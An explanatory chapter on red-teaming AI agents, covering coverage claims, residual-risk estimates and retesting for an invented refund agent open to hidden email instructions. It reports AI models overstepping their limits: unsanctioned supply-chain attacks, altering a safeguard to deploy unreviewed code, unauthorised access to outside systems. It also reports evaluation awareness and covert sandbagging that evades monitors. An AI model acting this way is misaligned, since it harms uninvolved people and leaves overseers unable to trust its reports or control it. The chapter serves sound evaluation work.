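OpenAI got a clean result of this kind when it tested whether Astra would attack systems it had no permission to touch. The test grew out of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. In each exercise, a model proves that it has broken into its target by retrieving a secret string called a flag. For some of the hardest exercises, OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, where a much easier attack could reach it. One planted target was an internal software package registry with a flaw that let an ordinary user become an administrator.

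OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum reasoning effort, mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned exercise legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI has also published other figures for Sol: 56% in its announcement before the launch, 48% in its launch post for what appears to be the same test, and 59.6% in a rerun of a slightly updated version that it added to the card on September 22. Astra's figure is zero in all of them, so there is little doubt that the models differ under these conditions.

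Calculating an upper bound for Astra requires the number of runs. According to the card, Astra also arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2% of cases in this test. A rate that low requires at least 400 cases. If OpenAI looked for attacks in the same cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound below 1%, although repeated runs of the same exercises are not fully independent.

The bound applies only to situations like those in the test. On September 9, OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of failures doesn't establish reliability, and that caution applies here. OpenAI calls the test limited evidence about other tasks, since it covers two planted services in unusually hard exercises. A broader test in the card did find failures. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, and an automated monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour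 in 34 of them, against 73 for Sol. In one case, a user asked for emergency changes and Astra altered a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code. If serious failures really occur in 34 of 54,218 tasks, a test of 300 such tasks would have an 83% chance of finding none.

On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a much less reassuring result in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim gets from someone else. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They gave models difficult hacking exercises and a list of networks the models were allowed to attack. Most runs began with a summary of many hours of earlier failed attempts, and internet access appeared to have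 been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the whole environment, so the model under test never reached a real network or person. AISI switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

AISI had a language model write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times. In a typical severe case, Astra noticed that the target used a piece of open-source software, wrote malicious code for it, created a false identity and asked the software's maintainer to accept the code. Sometimes it submitted harmless contributions first to gain the maintainer's trust. Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because many runs ended while the model was stuck on an earlier step, such as solving a simulated CAPTCHA. The zero for GPT-5.5 calls for as much caution as Astra's zero in the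 other test, since AISI tried GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attacked a planted target | 0% | 55.4% |
| AISI: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 29% | 6% |

The two tests rank the models in opposite orders, and both results can be correct. OpenAI planted a weak service inside the test infrastructure as a target, while AISI gave the models an apparent route to outsiders on the internet after a long series of failures. A model may have learned to avoid the first kind of target without learning a general rule about staying within its permissions. OpenAI says it built no training exercises to match its planted-target test, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, some of which may have resembled its test more than AISI's.

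The wording of the permission also mattered. In the ten scenarios where Astra had misbehaved most in early trials, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. AISI then added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the count fell to 4 of 49. A team that had run only 20 tests with that sentence would have had about an 18% chance of seeing no attacks. The system card includes early results from AISI in which Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs without an explicit ban and 2 of 500 with one. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI later made the simulation more realistic and the ten scenarios are the worst ones. Still, a reader who had taken 2 in 500 as the general rate of misbehavior under an explicit ban would have been too optimistic.

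AISI's 29% comes from scenarios its researchers requested because they were likely to provoke attacks on outsiders, and OpenAI's classifiers would probably have blocked much of this behaviour. The figure therefore does not estimate how often Astra attacks outsiders in ordinary use. A harder objection is that Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be simulated, and did so more often than the earlier models. A model that attacks only when it believes its targets are not real would be less dangerous than the figure implies. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the attacks. But they found that Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and that some of its reasons for suspecting a simulation were false. In one run, it dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*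 (Jackson, 2026) quotes a post in which Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment red team, makes the same argument.

AISI had seen similar reasoning from another company's model. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. That seems right for a launch decision, because a sign-off authority can't rely on a model to judge which people are real.

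### Showing that a test can find a flaw

The chance of detection in Bayes' rule is often a guess, but a red team can measure it roughly. Software engineers have planted faults in programs since the 1970s to see how many their colleagues find. At the invented retailer, an engineer outside the red team could hide ten flaws in a copy of the agent, such as a forgotten maintenance command or an order lookup that accepts a blank order number and returns every order. The testers would get their usual 160 hours and would not know how many flaws there are.

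If they find six, the estimated chance of detection is 60%, but with only ten flaws the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 88%. If the starting chance of a flaw is 30%, the chance that the real agent has one after a clean test is between 5% and 24%. That range is wide, but the manager would have no range without the exercise. The main weakness is that an engineer can only plant flaws he can think of. Real flaws that nobody has thought of are probably harder to find, so the 60% is likely too high.

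Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a similar exercise on a whole model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained the model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, without telling them the goal. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. Success in the exercise therefore depended on that access, and auditors who find nothing can cite this result to explain how much their own access strengthens their conclusion.

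An easier check is to run the same test on a system known to fail. OpenAI used Sol for this in its planted-target test. Sol attacked in more than half of the runs, which shows that the planted targets could prompt an attack and that the graders could recognise one. Astra's zero therefore can't be the result of a broken test. But Sol's failures show only that the test detects failures like Sol's. In AISI's scenarios, Astra did something that Sol did much less often, and a test that OpenAI had checked only against Sol could easily have missed it. The retailer could likewise attack an old version of its agent that had a known export flaw, but this would show only that its test detects flaws like that one.

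Another team's findings can also show that a search was weak. Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria and found none. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had more access, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. The comparison is rough, because the searches may have used different criteria and the outside teams may have started after some of the fixes, but it is still a reason not to treat the four teams' results as evidence that no jailbreak existed.

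With these additions, the testers could report on the database like this:

> None of our 300 attempts over 160 hours exported the customer database. The success rate for emails like those we tested is probably below 1%, but a determined attacker may find a different kind of email that works. In a blind exercise with the same amount of time, our team found 6 of 10 planted export flaws.

### Models that recognise a test

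A clean result is also weaker evidence if the system behaves differently during a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. Either can reduce the chance of detecting a flaw. If the invented testers' chance of finding a flaw fell from 60% to 20% because the agent recognised their emails, the manager's 15% estimate would rise to 26%.

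Recent models often show signs of evaluation awareness. Apollo Research found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. For GPT-5.5, the share was 27.7% at the high setting. Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal state and had a judge score the evidence. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test, and this influenced a choice it made. For three earlier Claude models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. Apollo and Anthropic counted different things, so their percentages don't show whether the Claude models are more aware of evaluation than Astra or GPT-5.5.

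A model can recognise tests far more often than it says so. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Astra also has unusual control over its written reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, users told models how to write their reasoning, for example in alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. A red-team report therefore can't rule out that a model recognised a test just because the model never mentioned one.

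How often a model recognises a test matters less to a sign-off authority than how that recognition affects its behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which hides flaws, or worse, because it thinks the consequences aren't real. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for giving almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size. OpenAI made a partial attempt to measure the effect for Astra. In its replay of staff tasks, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than Sol, and about 57% fewer after OpenAI removed every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Stated awareness therefore doesn't seem to explain Astra's better result, although this method can't remove tasks in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

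Replaying real work also gives a model fewer reasons to suspect a test. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the original run from a pair, it picked Astra's replay 42.6% of the time. It would have picked a perfect imitation 50% of the time. The invented retailer could likewise hide its malicious instructions in real complaints from past customers, with the names and addresses changed.

Sandbagging is harder to rule out. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, the model could do so without alerting monitors built to catch sandbagging. Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted the card's statement that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." In a 2025 exercise, AISI tried ten methods of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some models to underperform, and a second team, which didn't know which ones, could not reliably tell them from ordinary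 models.

When a red team uses an AI model as the attacker, the model may hold back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on November 5 that Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, including red teaming, and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed it. If such a model made the 300 attempts on the retailer's database, all of them could have failed because it wasn't trying hard enough. The planted flaws are a partial check. If the attacking model misses flaws it could find in other settings, it is either holding back or unsuited to the job. The engineer has to make the planted flaws look like ordinary mistakes, because a model that recognises the exercise may work harder on them than on the real agent.

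## Claims about coverage

The testers' 300 failed attempts on the invented retailer's database are evidence only about emails like the ones they sent. The manager also needs to know which threats, attackers and methods they left out. A coverage claim should include this information, but in reports "coverage" can mean any of four things: the threats the testers considered, the parts of the system they reached, the attack methods they tried or the effort they spent. A report can show high coverage in one sense and low coverage in the others.

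### Four meanings of coverage

A count of the threat categories covered helps a reader check whether the testers overlooked a whole type of harm. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a "Coverage Score", the number of threat categories, out of six, that its automated attacks activated. A full score doesn't show how thoroughly the attacks explored each category, or whether the list left out a category it should have included.

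Coverage of the system means which of its components were tested. The refund agent consists of a language model, a system prompt, an order lookup, a payment tool and a customer database, and after launch a clerk will work alongside it. Testers who reached everything except the clerk can support a claim about how the software parts work together, but not about the service that customers will use. Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the product around it. They add that most AI experts fail to consider insiders, and that most testing is in English only.

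A count of attack methods shows how varied the search was, provided the testers used the methods they list. Dheekonda and colleagues write that their tool lets operators achieve "comprehensive coverage". It offers more than 45 attacks and 450 "transforms", which rewrite a prompt in ways such as translating or encoding it. But those numbers count the methods available, and in their summary of the trial against Llama Scout, they attribute the 85% success rate to one of the attacks, combined with transforms. A report should list the methods the testers used for each goal and group those that exploit the same weakness, since translating a request into ten languages may count as only one method.

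System cards often give effort as hours, headcounts or computing time, like the 200,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI estimated for part of its work on Astra. These figures support a claim about the attacker budget, namely that someone with the same skills and less time would probably do no better. They don't measure what the testers missed, since a team can spend 480 hours on variants of one trick. A large number of tests can also provide little evidence. Kaur calculates that one failure of the more informative procedure from the earlier example (90% success against dangerous systems, 10% against acceptable ones) is as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 harmless replies to benchmark prompts with much lower success rates (0.1% against unsafe systems, 0.05% against acceptable ones).

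### The coverage table

The testers can combine threats, methods and access in one table and enter their effort in the cells. For the invented refund agent, it might look like this:

| Threat | Hidden instructions, system prompt known | Posing as staff, system prompt known | Any email, system prompt unknown | Text planted in order records by an employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a refund | 210 attempts, 11 successes | 90 attempts, 1 success | Empty: no time | Empty: no staff account |
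| Disclose another customer's details | 140 attempts, 9 successes | 160 attempts, 19 successes | Empty: no time | Empty: no staff account |
| Export the database | 250 attempts, 0 successes | 50 attempts, 0 successes | Empty: failed even with the prompt | Empty: no staff account |
| Get a refund with a false complaint | Empty: fraud team tests this | Empty: fraud team tests this | Empty: fraud team tests this | Empty: nobody tests this |

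The empty cells are the most useful part, as long as the report explains why each one is empty. The manager can pay for more work to fill the cells marked "no time", and she can have someone issue the testers a staff account to fill the cells that require one. The last cell in the bottom row is empty because the red team assumed that the fraud team looked at everyone, when it looks only at customers. A list of completed tests would not have revealed that gap.

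Some of the filled cells contain little evidence. The testers posed as staff in only 50 of their 300 attempts to export the database, so by the rule of three that method could still succeed up to about 6% of the time, even though the bound for all 300 attempts is 1%.

The testers shouldn't convert the table into a percentage. They filled 6 of 16 cells, or 38%, but could raise that figure by deleting the bottom row. The cells also differ in importance. An employee who can export the database may matter more than all the false complaints together.

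Public catalogues can suggest the rows and columns of a coverage table. MITRE ATLAS, kept by the American nonprofit MITRE, lists tactics and techniques for attacking AI systems, and OWASP publishes a list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models. An outside catalogue helps a team notice what it has missed, and shared names make it easier to compare two reports.

The same catalogues can make a test look more complete than it was. They list general techniques that someone has already described, so they won't include weaknesses specific to one deployment, such as a retailer's odd rule about gift cards. A team that tries one email per technique can mark every technique as covered without testing any of them properly. The labels may also be added after the attacks. Dheekonda and colleagues' tool automatically maps its findings to ATLAS and the OWASP list, which helps with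 sorting, but a map of findings shows only where attacks succeeded and omits techniques that failed or that nobody tried. To support a coverage claim, testers need to label every attempt.

### How instructions limit what testers find

Testers receive instructions on what to look for before they begin. A November 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues showed that rewording instructions can change attack success rates. They also reviewed 228 red-team exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways. Some said only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

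The 45 versions in the experiment were based on texts by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and AISI, and covered three types of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail. For bodily harm, the instructions named physical harm in general, then loss of life, then loss of life with an emphasis on making the poison ricin. GLM-4.7-Flash attacked three Mistral models and two GLM models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the replies. After removing failed responses, the researchers had 20,812 results.

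Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of harm and 14.4% when they didn't. With explicit definitions, the success rate was 15.1%, compared with 18.7% without them. Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate than short or long ones. The effect of detail depended on the target. Against GLM-5.2, instructions that named only physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, but those that mentioned ricin succeeded only 5.3% of the time, probably because the model has strong safeguards against explicit requests of that kind. A team told to look for ricin recipes could wrongly conclude that such a model resists requests for physical harm in general.

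The researchers estimated how much the odds of success typically shift when one factor changes. Naming a different type of harm shifted the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and switching to a different target model shifted them by a factor of about 1.31. These shifts would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. Feffer and colleagues conclude that finding few harms in one area is evidence about the testers' instructions as well as the model, and that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that testers were never told to look for.

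The conclusion is sound, but the comparison behind it is rough. It covers three types of harm and five models, and models may be weaker against some harms than others regardless of the instructions. The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so some other feature of those texts could explain the effects attributed to the examples and definitions. The main patterns did hold when a frontier model replaced the attacker, and again when it was the target.

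At the retailer, the testers found 28 disclosures and 12 diverted refunds. If their instructions included three worked examples of disclosures and none of diverted refunds, that may explain part of the difference. The manager could give a new tester only the instruction "make this agent do something we would regret" and see whether he finds a threat missing from the table.

### Counting code and combinations

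A program's code is finite, so software engineers can measure some kinds of coverage exactly. NASA requires complete "modified condition/decision coverage" for safety-critical software. Tests must make every decision in the code come out both true and false, and show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the refund agent's payment tool pays only if the amount is at most $200 and the account belongs to the customer. Three tests are enough for this rule: one payment that meets both conditions, one that is too large but goes to the customer's account, and one that is within the limit but goes to someone else's account.

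Complete code coverage means that the tests ran every existing branch, but the code may still be wrong. If the programmer forgot the account check, the tests have no such check to run, and two payments would cover all the remaining code. The retailer can and should measure coverage for the payment tool and the order lookup.

A red-team report can't claim that testers tried every email a language model might receive. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible emails of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but nobody could list all the ones that make sense, and the model may react differently to two that mean the same thing.

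Researchers have tried to measure coverage by counting a model's internal units instead. Neuron coverage dates from 2017 and has many variants, according to *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026). *RACC* (2026) argues that most of them need too much computing for a large language model and treat all neurons alike, though only some of the internal activity bears on safety. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, also found that a leading measure violates two basic principles: extra tests should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests shouldn't matter. A neuron coverage percentage is therefore poor support for a deployment decision.

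Combinatorial coverage is a partial substitute for exhaustive testing. The testers choose a few features of the input, list the possible values of each, and count the combinations they have tried. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors trigger most software failures, and that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six. Testers can therefore find many faults without trying every combination of all the features.

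Suppose the refund agent's testers vary the payment method, the language, the pretext, where they hide the instruction and the customer's order history, with four options for each. There are 1,024 combinations, but a well-chosen set of 16 emails includes every pair of options. If the agent fails whenever a customer writes in Spanish about a gift card, one of those emails will reveal the failure. If the failure also requires one particular pretext, the set has only a one-in-four chance of including an email that triggers it.

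Ordinary test suites leave many combinations untried. NIST lists a spacecraft control suite that covered 94% of pairs but only 54% of five-way combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* suggests using the untested share to help estimate the remaining risk. But that share reflects only the features the testers thought to vary, and using it this way assumes that one try per combination is enough. If a combination makes the agent fail 4% of the time, the testers need about 75 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Trying each of the 16 emails 75 times would take 1,200 attempts, more than the team made for all three goals.

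*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) checked how well such sets work on models that answer questions about photographs. It degraded each photograph and each question in five ways at four strengths, then tested all 400 pairings of a photograph change with a question change. For two Qwen models, 26% to 29% of the questions that had passed every test with only one change failed under at least one pairing. Fewer than 0.6% of the paired tests on those questions failed, so an average success rate would have nearly hidden the problem.

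Sets of 25 tests that covered every pair of settings found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Running the tests with the strongest changes first found 65% to 68% within the same number of tests, and ordering them by where other models had failed found about 80%. The study tested accidental changes, such as blur and typing errors, on small models, so the percentages don't apply to attacks on a refund agent. It is still a good reason to choose combinations based on earlier failures instead of relying on pairs alone.

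### Estimating what the testers haven't found

Combinations measure how much of a list the testers have worked through. To estimate what lies outside the list, they can look at how often their successes repeat. The refund agent's 40 successful attacks fall into 12 kinds. Seven kinds appeared 11, 8, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 2 times, and five appeared only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is

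kinds seen once / all successes = 5/40 = 12.5%.

This is because if you remove one of the 40 successes at random, there is a 5 in 40 chance that it was the only one of its kind, and so would have counted as new if it had come last. According to *When To Stop Fuzzing*, in the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War.

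The 12.5% is the chance that a success is of a new kind, while the chance that any one attempt finds a new kind is 5/900, or about one in 180. At 32 minutes per attempt, the testers should expect to find the next new kind after about 96 hours of work. The estimate doesn't show how many kinds remain or how severe they are. The 12.5% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from near zero to about 27% by a standard approximation.

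The estimate also depends on how the testers classify attacks. If they decide that the five single cases are really two kinds, one seen three times and the other twice, the estimate drops to zero. So before they start, they should write down what makes two attacks the same kind, preferably by asking whether one repair would stop both.

Most of the research on such estimates for software comes from fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to software and watches for failures. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares fuzzing to an ecologist's survey of a rainforest. The rare species in a sample of insects indicate how many species the ecologist has missed. Similarly, the behaviors a fuzzer has rarely seen indicate how likely the next input is to make the program do something new, which is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a new bug. Böhme tested the estimators on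 six open-source programs over a total of more than eight months of fuzzing and found them reasonably accurate.

Simple estimates of residual risk are less reliable when a fuzzer uses earlier results to choose later inputs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) examines this case. The chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign, and the simple estimates are systematically too low. An engineer who trusts them might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level she thinks she has already reached.

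*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) reports an error in the opposite direction. Pieces of code often run together, so one unusual input can reach hundreds of them for the first time. In the paper's illustration, the 100th run of a program enters a long, rarely used branch, and the estimated chance of reaching new code jumps from 4% to an impossible 1,021%. Counting each run once, however many new pieces it reaches, lowers the estimate to 3%. This result is compatible with the previous one, which concerns fuzzers that learn rather than code that runs together.

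Like a fuzzer that learns from its results, a red team tries more of what has worked. When a tester finds an email that succeeds, she sends nine variants, and a kind of attack seen once becomes a kind seen ten times. This lowers the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack will be of a new kind, although the team has explored nothing new. Testers can reduce this error by leaving deliberate variants out of the count. An attacker who invents a new method after launch is a harder problem, because the estimate is valid only if future attacks come from the same mixture as past ones.

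Two independent teams can provide another estimate through capture-recapture, which biologists use to count animals. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains it with frogs. If biologists catch and mark 41 frogs, and six of the 62 they catch a week later have marks, the pond holds about 41 × 62 / 6, or 424 frogs, though a correction for small samples gives 377. For the refund agent, a second team might find 10 kinds of successful attack, including 6 of the first team's 12. If those 10 are half of all kinds, just as the 6 are half of the first team's, the total would be 20. The teams would have found 16 between them, leaving about four undiscovered.

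This works only if the teams search independently and every kind is equally easy to find, and neither condition is likely to hold. If both teams learned from the same course and share 8 kinds instead of 6, the estimated total falls to 15. Together they have found 14, so only one kind seems to remain. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* that violated assumptions lead to underestimates of the remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no model accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Geer suggested at least three independent penetration tests, which may still be too few.

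Hiring a different company doesn't guarantee independence if both companies use the same attacking model. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker from OpenAI whose attempts looked very diverse on inspection, but acknowledges that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't consider. A second team adds more if it works differently, for example by pairing an automated attacker with a former fraud investigator. The agent must also stay the same throughout testing. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) warns that estimates of remaining flaws may have little value if developers are changing the code quickly.

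*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that the supply of undiscovered flaws is unlimited for practical purposes, based on a theorem that no general method can decide every question about what programs do. A theorem about all programs doesn't settle how many flaws one particular agent has. But if the agent's supply of flaws is unlimited in this sense, an estimate such as "about four remain" is meaningless. The Good-Turing estimate would still make sense because it doesn't assume a finite total, so the rate at which new kinds of flaws appear is the better number to report for a launch decision.

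### When to stop

Engineers who run fuzzers can set a limit in advance. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the example of stopping when the program reaches fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. A red team can do the same with new kinds of success, but it needs protection against stopping early because its members have run out of ideas. At the invented retailer, the testers and the manager could agree on this rule before the work begins:

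> We will stop when every cell of the coverage table has either at least 100 attempts or a reason for leaving it out that the manager has accepted, and two testers new to the project have made 300 further attempts without finding a new kind of success. If the agent changes, the 300 attempts start again. If the money or time runs out first, we will report that and how often new kinds of success were still appearing.

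The 300 attempts would take the two new testers about two weeks. If they found nothing new, similar attempts would probably produce a new kind of successful email less than 1% of the time. The testers should choose their own methods and should not see the earlier successful emails, or they will repeat them. Someone should also test whether they can find planted flaws, because a team could otherwise meet the rule by sending 300 harmless complaints.

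The refund agent would probably fail. If new kinds continue to appear about once in 180 attempts, the chance of 300 attempts without one is about 19%. With the launch two weeks away, the manager can postpone it or release an agent that she expects to fail in ways nobody has seen. If she releases it, she needs safeguards that limit the damage whichever email gets through, such as a low cap on refunds and access to only one customer's record at a time.

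## Fixes, retests and the statement of residual risk

The engineers at the invented retailer are changing the agent while their manager studies the test results, so she needs the current status of each finding. A finding is fixed if the engineers have removed its cause and a retest has confirmed it. It is reduced if the cause remains but a safeguard makes the attack rarer or less harmful, and accepted if someone with the authority to tolerate the risk has decided to do so. Every other finding is open, including one with a promising repair that nobody has retested. "Mitigated" is a poor label because it could mean either fixed or reduced.

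Each finding also needs an owner and a date. For the refund agent, with a launch planned for 28 May, the list might look like this:

| Finding | Status | Reason | Owner | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People posing as staff can order refunds | Fixed | Staff now order refunds in a separate system, and the retest found no way around it | Payments engineer | Closed 14 May |
| Hidden instructions divert refunds | Reduced | A new name check cut successes from 12 to 1 in 300 | Payments engineer | Log review 1 July |
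| Agent discloses other customers' details | Open | A filter cut successes from 28 to 9 in 300 | Data engineer | New order lookup due 5 June |
| Agent recites its system prompt | Accepted | The testers had already read the prompt, so their results allow for the leak | Manager | Review 1 September |

The accepted finding has a date because the reason for accepting it may stop being true, for example if someone adds a password to the prompt. US government agencies ask for a similar list of open weaknesses and repair dates when they authorise a cloud service.

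### Blocking an attack or removing its class

Engineers could block the twelve emails that diverted refunds by rejecting any email that contains a phrase from them, but a reworded attack would get through. A better repair is a check in the payment tool that compares the name on the account with the name on the order. The tool is ordinary code, so it rejects a mismatch regardless of the language model's output. This stops every attack, known or new, that depends on the missing check.

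A retest that only resends the old emails can't tell these two repairs apart. It may not even show that the old emails have stopped working. If each of the twelve works 4% of the time, there is a 61% chance that all twelve will fail when the testers resend them once, even if the engineers have changed nothing. The testers have to repeat each email about 75 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work again, and then move step by step away from the original attack:

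| What the testers change | What a success would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The repair doesn't block even the known attack |
| Wording, language and pretext | The repair blocks certain phrases, and the weakness remains |
| Place of the instruction, such as the subject line or an order note | The repair covers only one way in |
| Payment method and type of account | The new check has exceptions |
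| The attack itself, after reading how the repair works | An attacker who studies the repair can get around it |

The testers should devote a large share of their attempts to the fifth row, since Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. The testers should also send ordinary complaints, because a fix that blocks honest customers' refunds will not last long.

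The retailer's engineers chose the name check. In the retest, one of the 300 emails still diverted a refund. The tester had opened a bank account under a name one letter different from the customer's, and the tool accepts small spelling differences because customers mistype. The improvement is very unlikely to be luck, because if the repair had no effect, each of the 13 successful attacks would be equally likely to have occurred in either test, and the chance of at most one occurring in the retest would be about 0.2%. The repair removed the original weakness but left a narrower one that takes more work to exploit.

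A developer that finds one failure has to look for others like it. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access (Anthropic, 2026). The AI-driven search behind that scan missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic noticed these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, the independent evaluator. A developer that reports finding no further cases should therefore explain how it decided where to look.

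### What the remaining refund risk costs

The retailer's fraud team expects about 5,000 hostile emails a month. Before the repair, a 4% success rate would have meant 200 diverted refunds a month, or $40,000 at $200 each. After it, the expected loss is

5,000 × 1/300 × $200 ≈ $3,300 a month.

A single success is weak evidence of the success rate, so the manager also needs an upper bound. If the expected number of successes in 300 attempts is λ, the chance of seeing one or none is approximately e^−λ × (1 + λ). That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 4.74, which gives a 95% one-sided upper bound of 4.74/300, or 1.58%. At that rate, attackers would divert 79 refunds a month and the retailer would lose about $15,800.

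The manager can compare both figures with what the agent saves in staff time, and within a month or two can check against the payment log whether they were about right. Both figures assume that attackers will send emails like the testers'. An attacker who learns the trick with the misspelt name could succeed much more often than 1.58% of the time, although he would need a new bank account for almost every victim. If every hostile email worked, the loss would be $1 million a month.

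Disclosure attempts still succeed 9 times in 300. At the same volume, that would mean about 150 disclosures a month, or about 260 at the upper bound. The manager has no obvious way to put a monetary value on each disclosure. The harm falls on customers who have no say in the decision, and one disclosed address could do far more harm than another. If she adopted the rule that any such disclosure blocks the launch until a repair passes a retest, she does not need this calculation. The current filter searches outgoing replies for names and addresses but misses some. The planned order lookup would return only the sender's own orders, so the model would never receive the details it now discloses. The lookup will be ready eight days after the planned launch, and the finding stays open until the lookup passes a retest.

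### Catastrophic harms

The refund calculation works because each loss is small and has a known limit, and because thefts are frequent enough for the retailer to correct a bad estimate. None of this is true of the harms that worry AI developers most. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

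Suppose a model could contribute to a disaster costing $200 billion, and experts put the annual chance between one in a million and one in a thousand. The expected loss is then between $200,000 and $200 million a year, and a developer could defend almost any decision by choosing a figure from that range. Testing can't narrow the range much, because by the rule of three a developer would need about three million years of use without a disaster to support the lower probability. The $200 billion is itself a guess, and it leaves out the deaths. An average is also a poor guide to an irreversible event that might happen once.

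Experts may not even agree on a range. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for the dangers of automated research, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Clymer and colleagues' method for converting red-team results into expected harm can show which assumptions affect the estimate most, but it can't supply probabilities that nobody knows. Developers therefore usually describe catastrophic risk in words.

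### Writing down the residual risk

Whether in words or numbers, a statement of residual risk should name the harm and who could cause it, and say how likely it is and how uncertain that estimate is. It should list the safeguards the estimate relies on, the assumptions behind it and the conditions that would void it. For the diverted refunds, that takes one paragraph:

> An outsider could divert customers' refunds by email. If attackers send 5,000 emails a month like those we tested, we expect about 17 thefts costing $3,300 in total, and probably no more than 79 costing $15,800. We rely on the name check and the $200 limit. We assume the clerk stops no thefts, because nobody has tested how well he catches fraud. We also assume that few attackers will open bank accounts under near-identical names. This statement is void if the payment log shows more than 30 thefts in a month, or if anyone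 changes the model, the system prompt or the payment tool.

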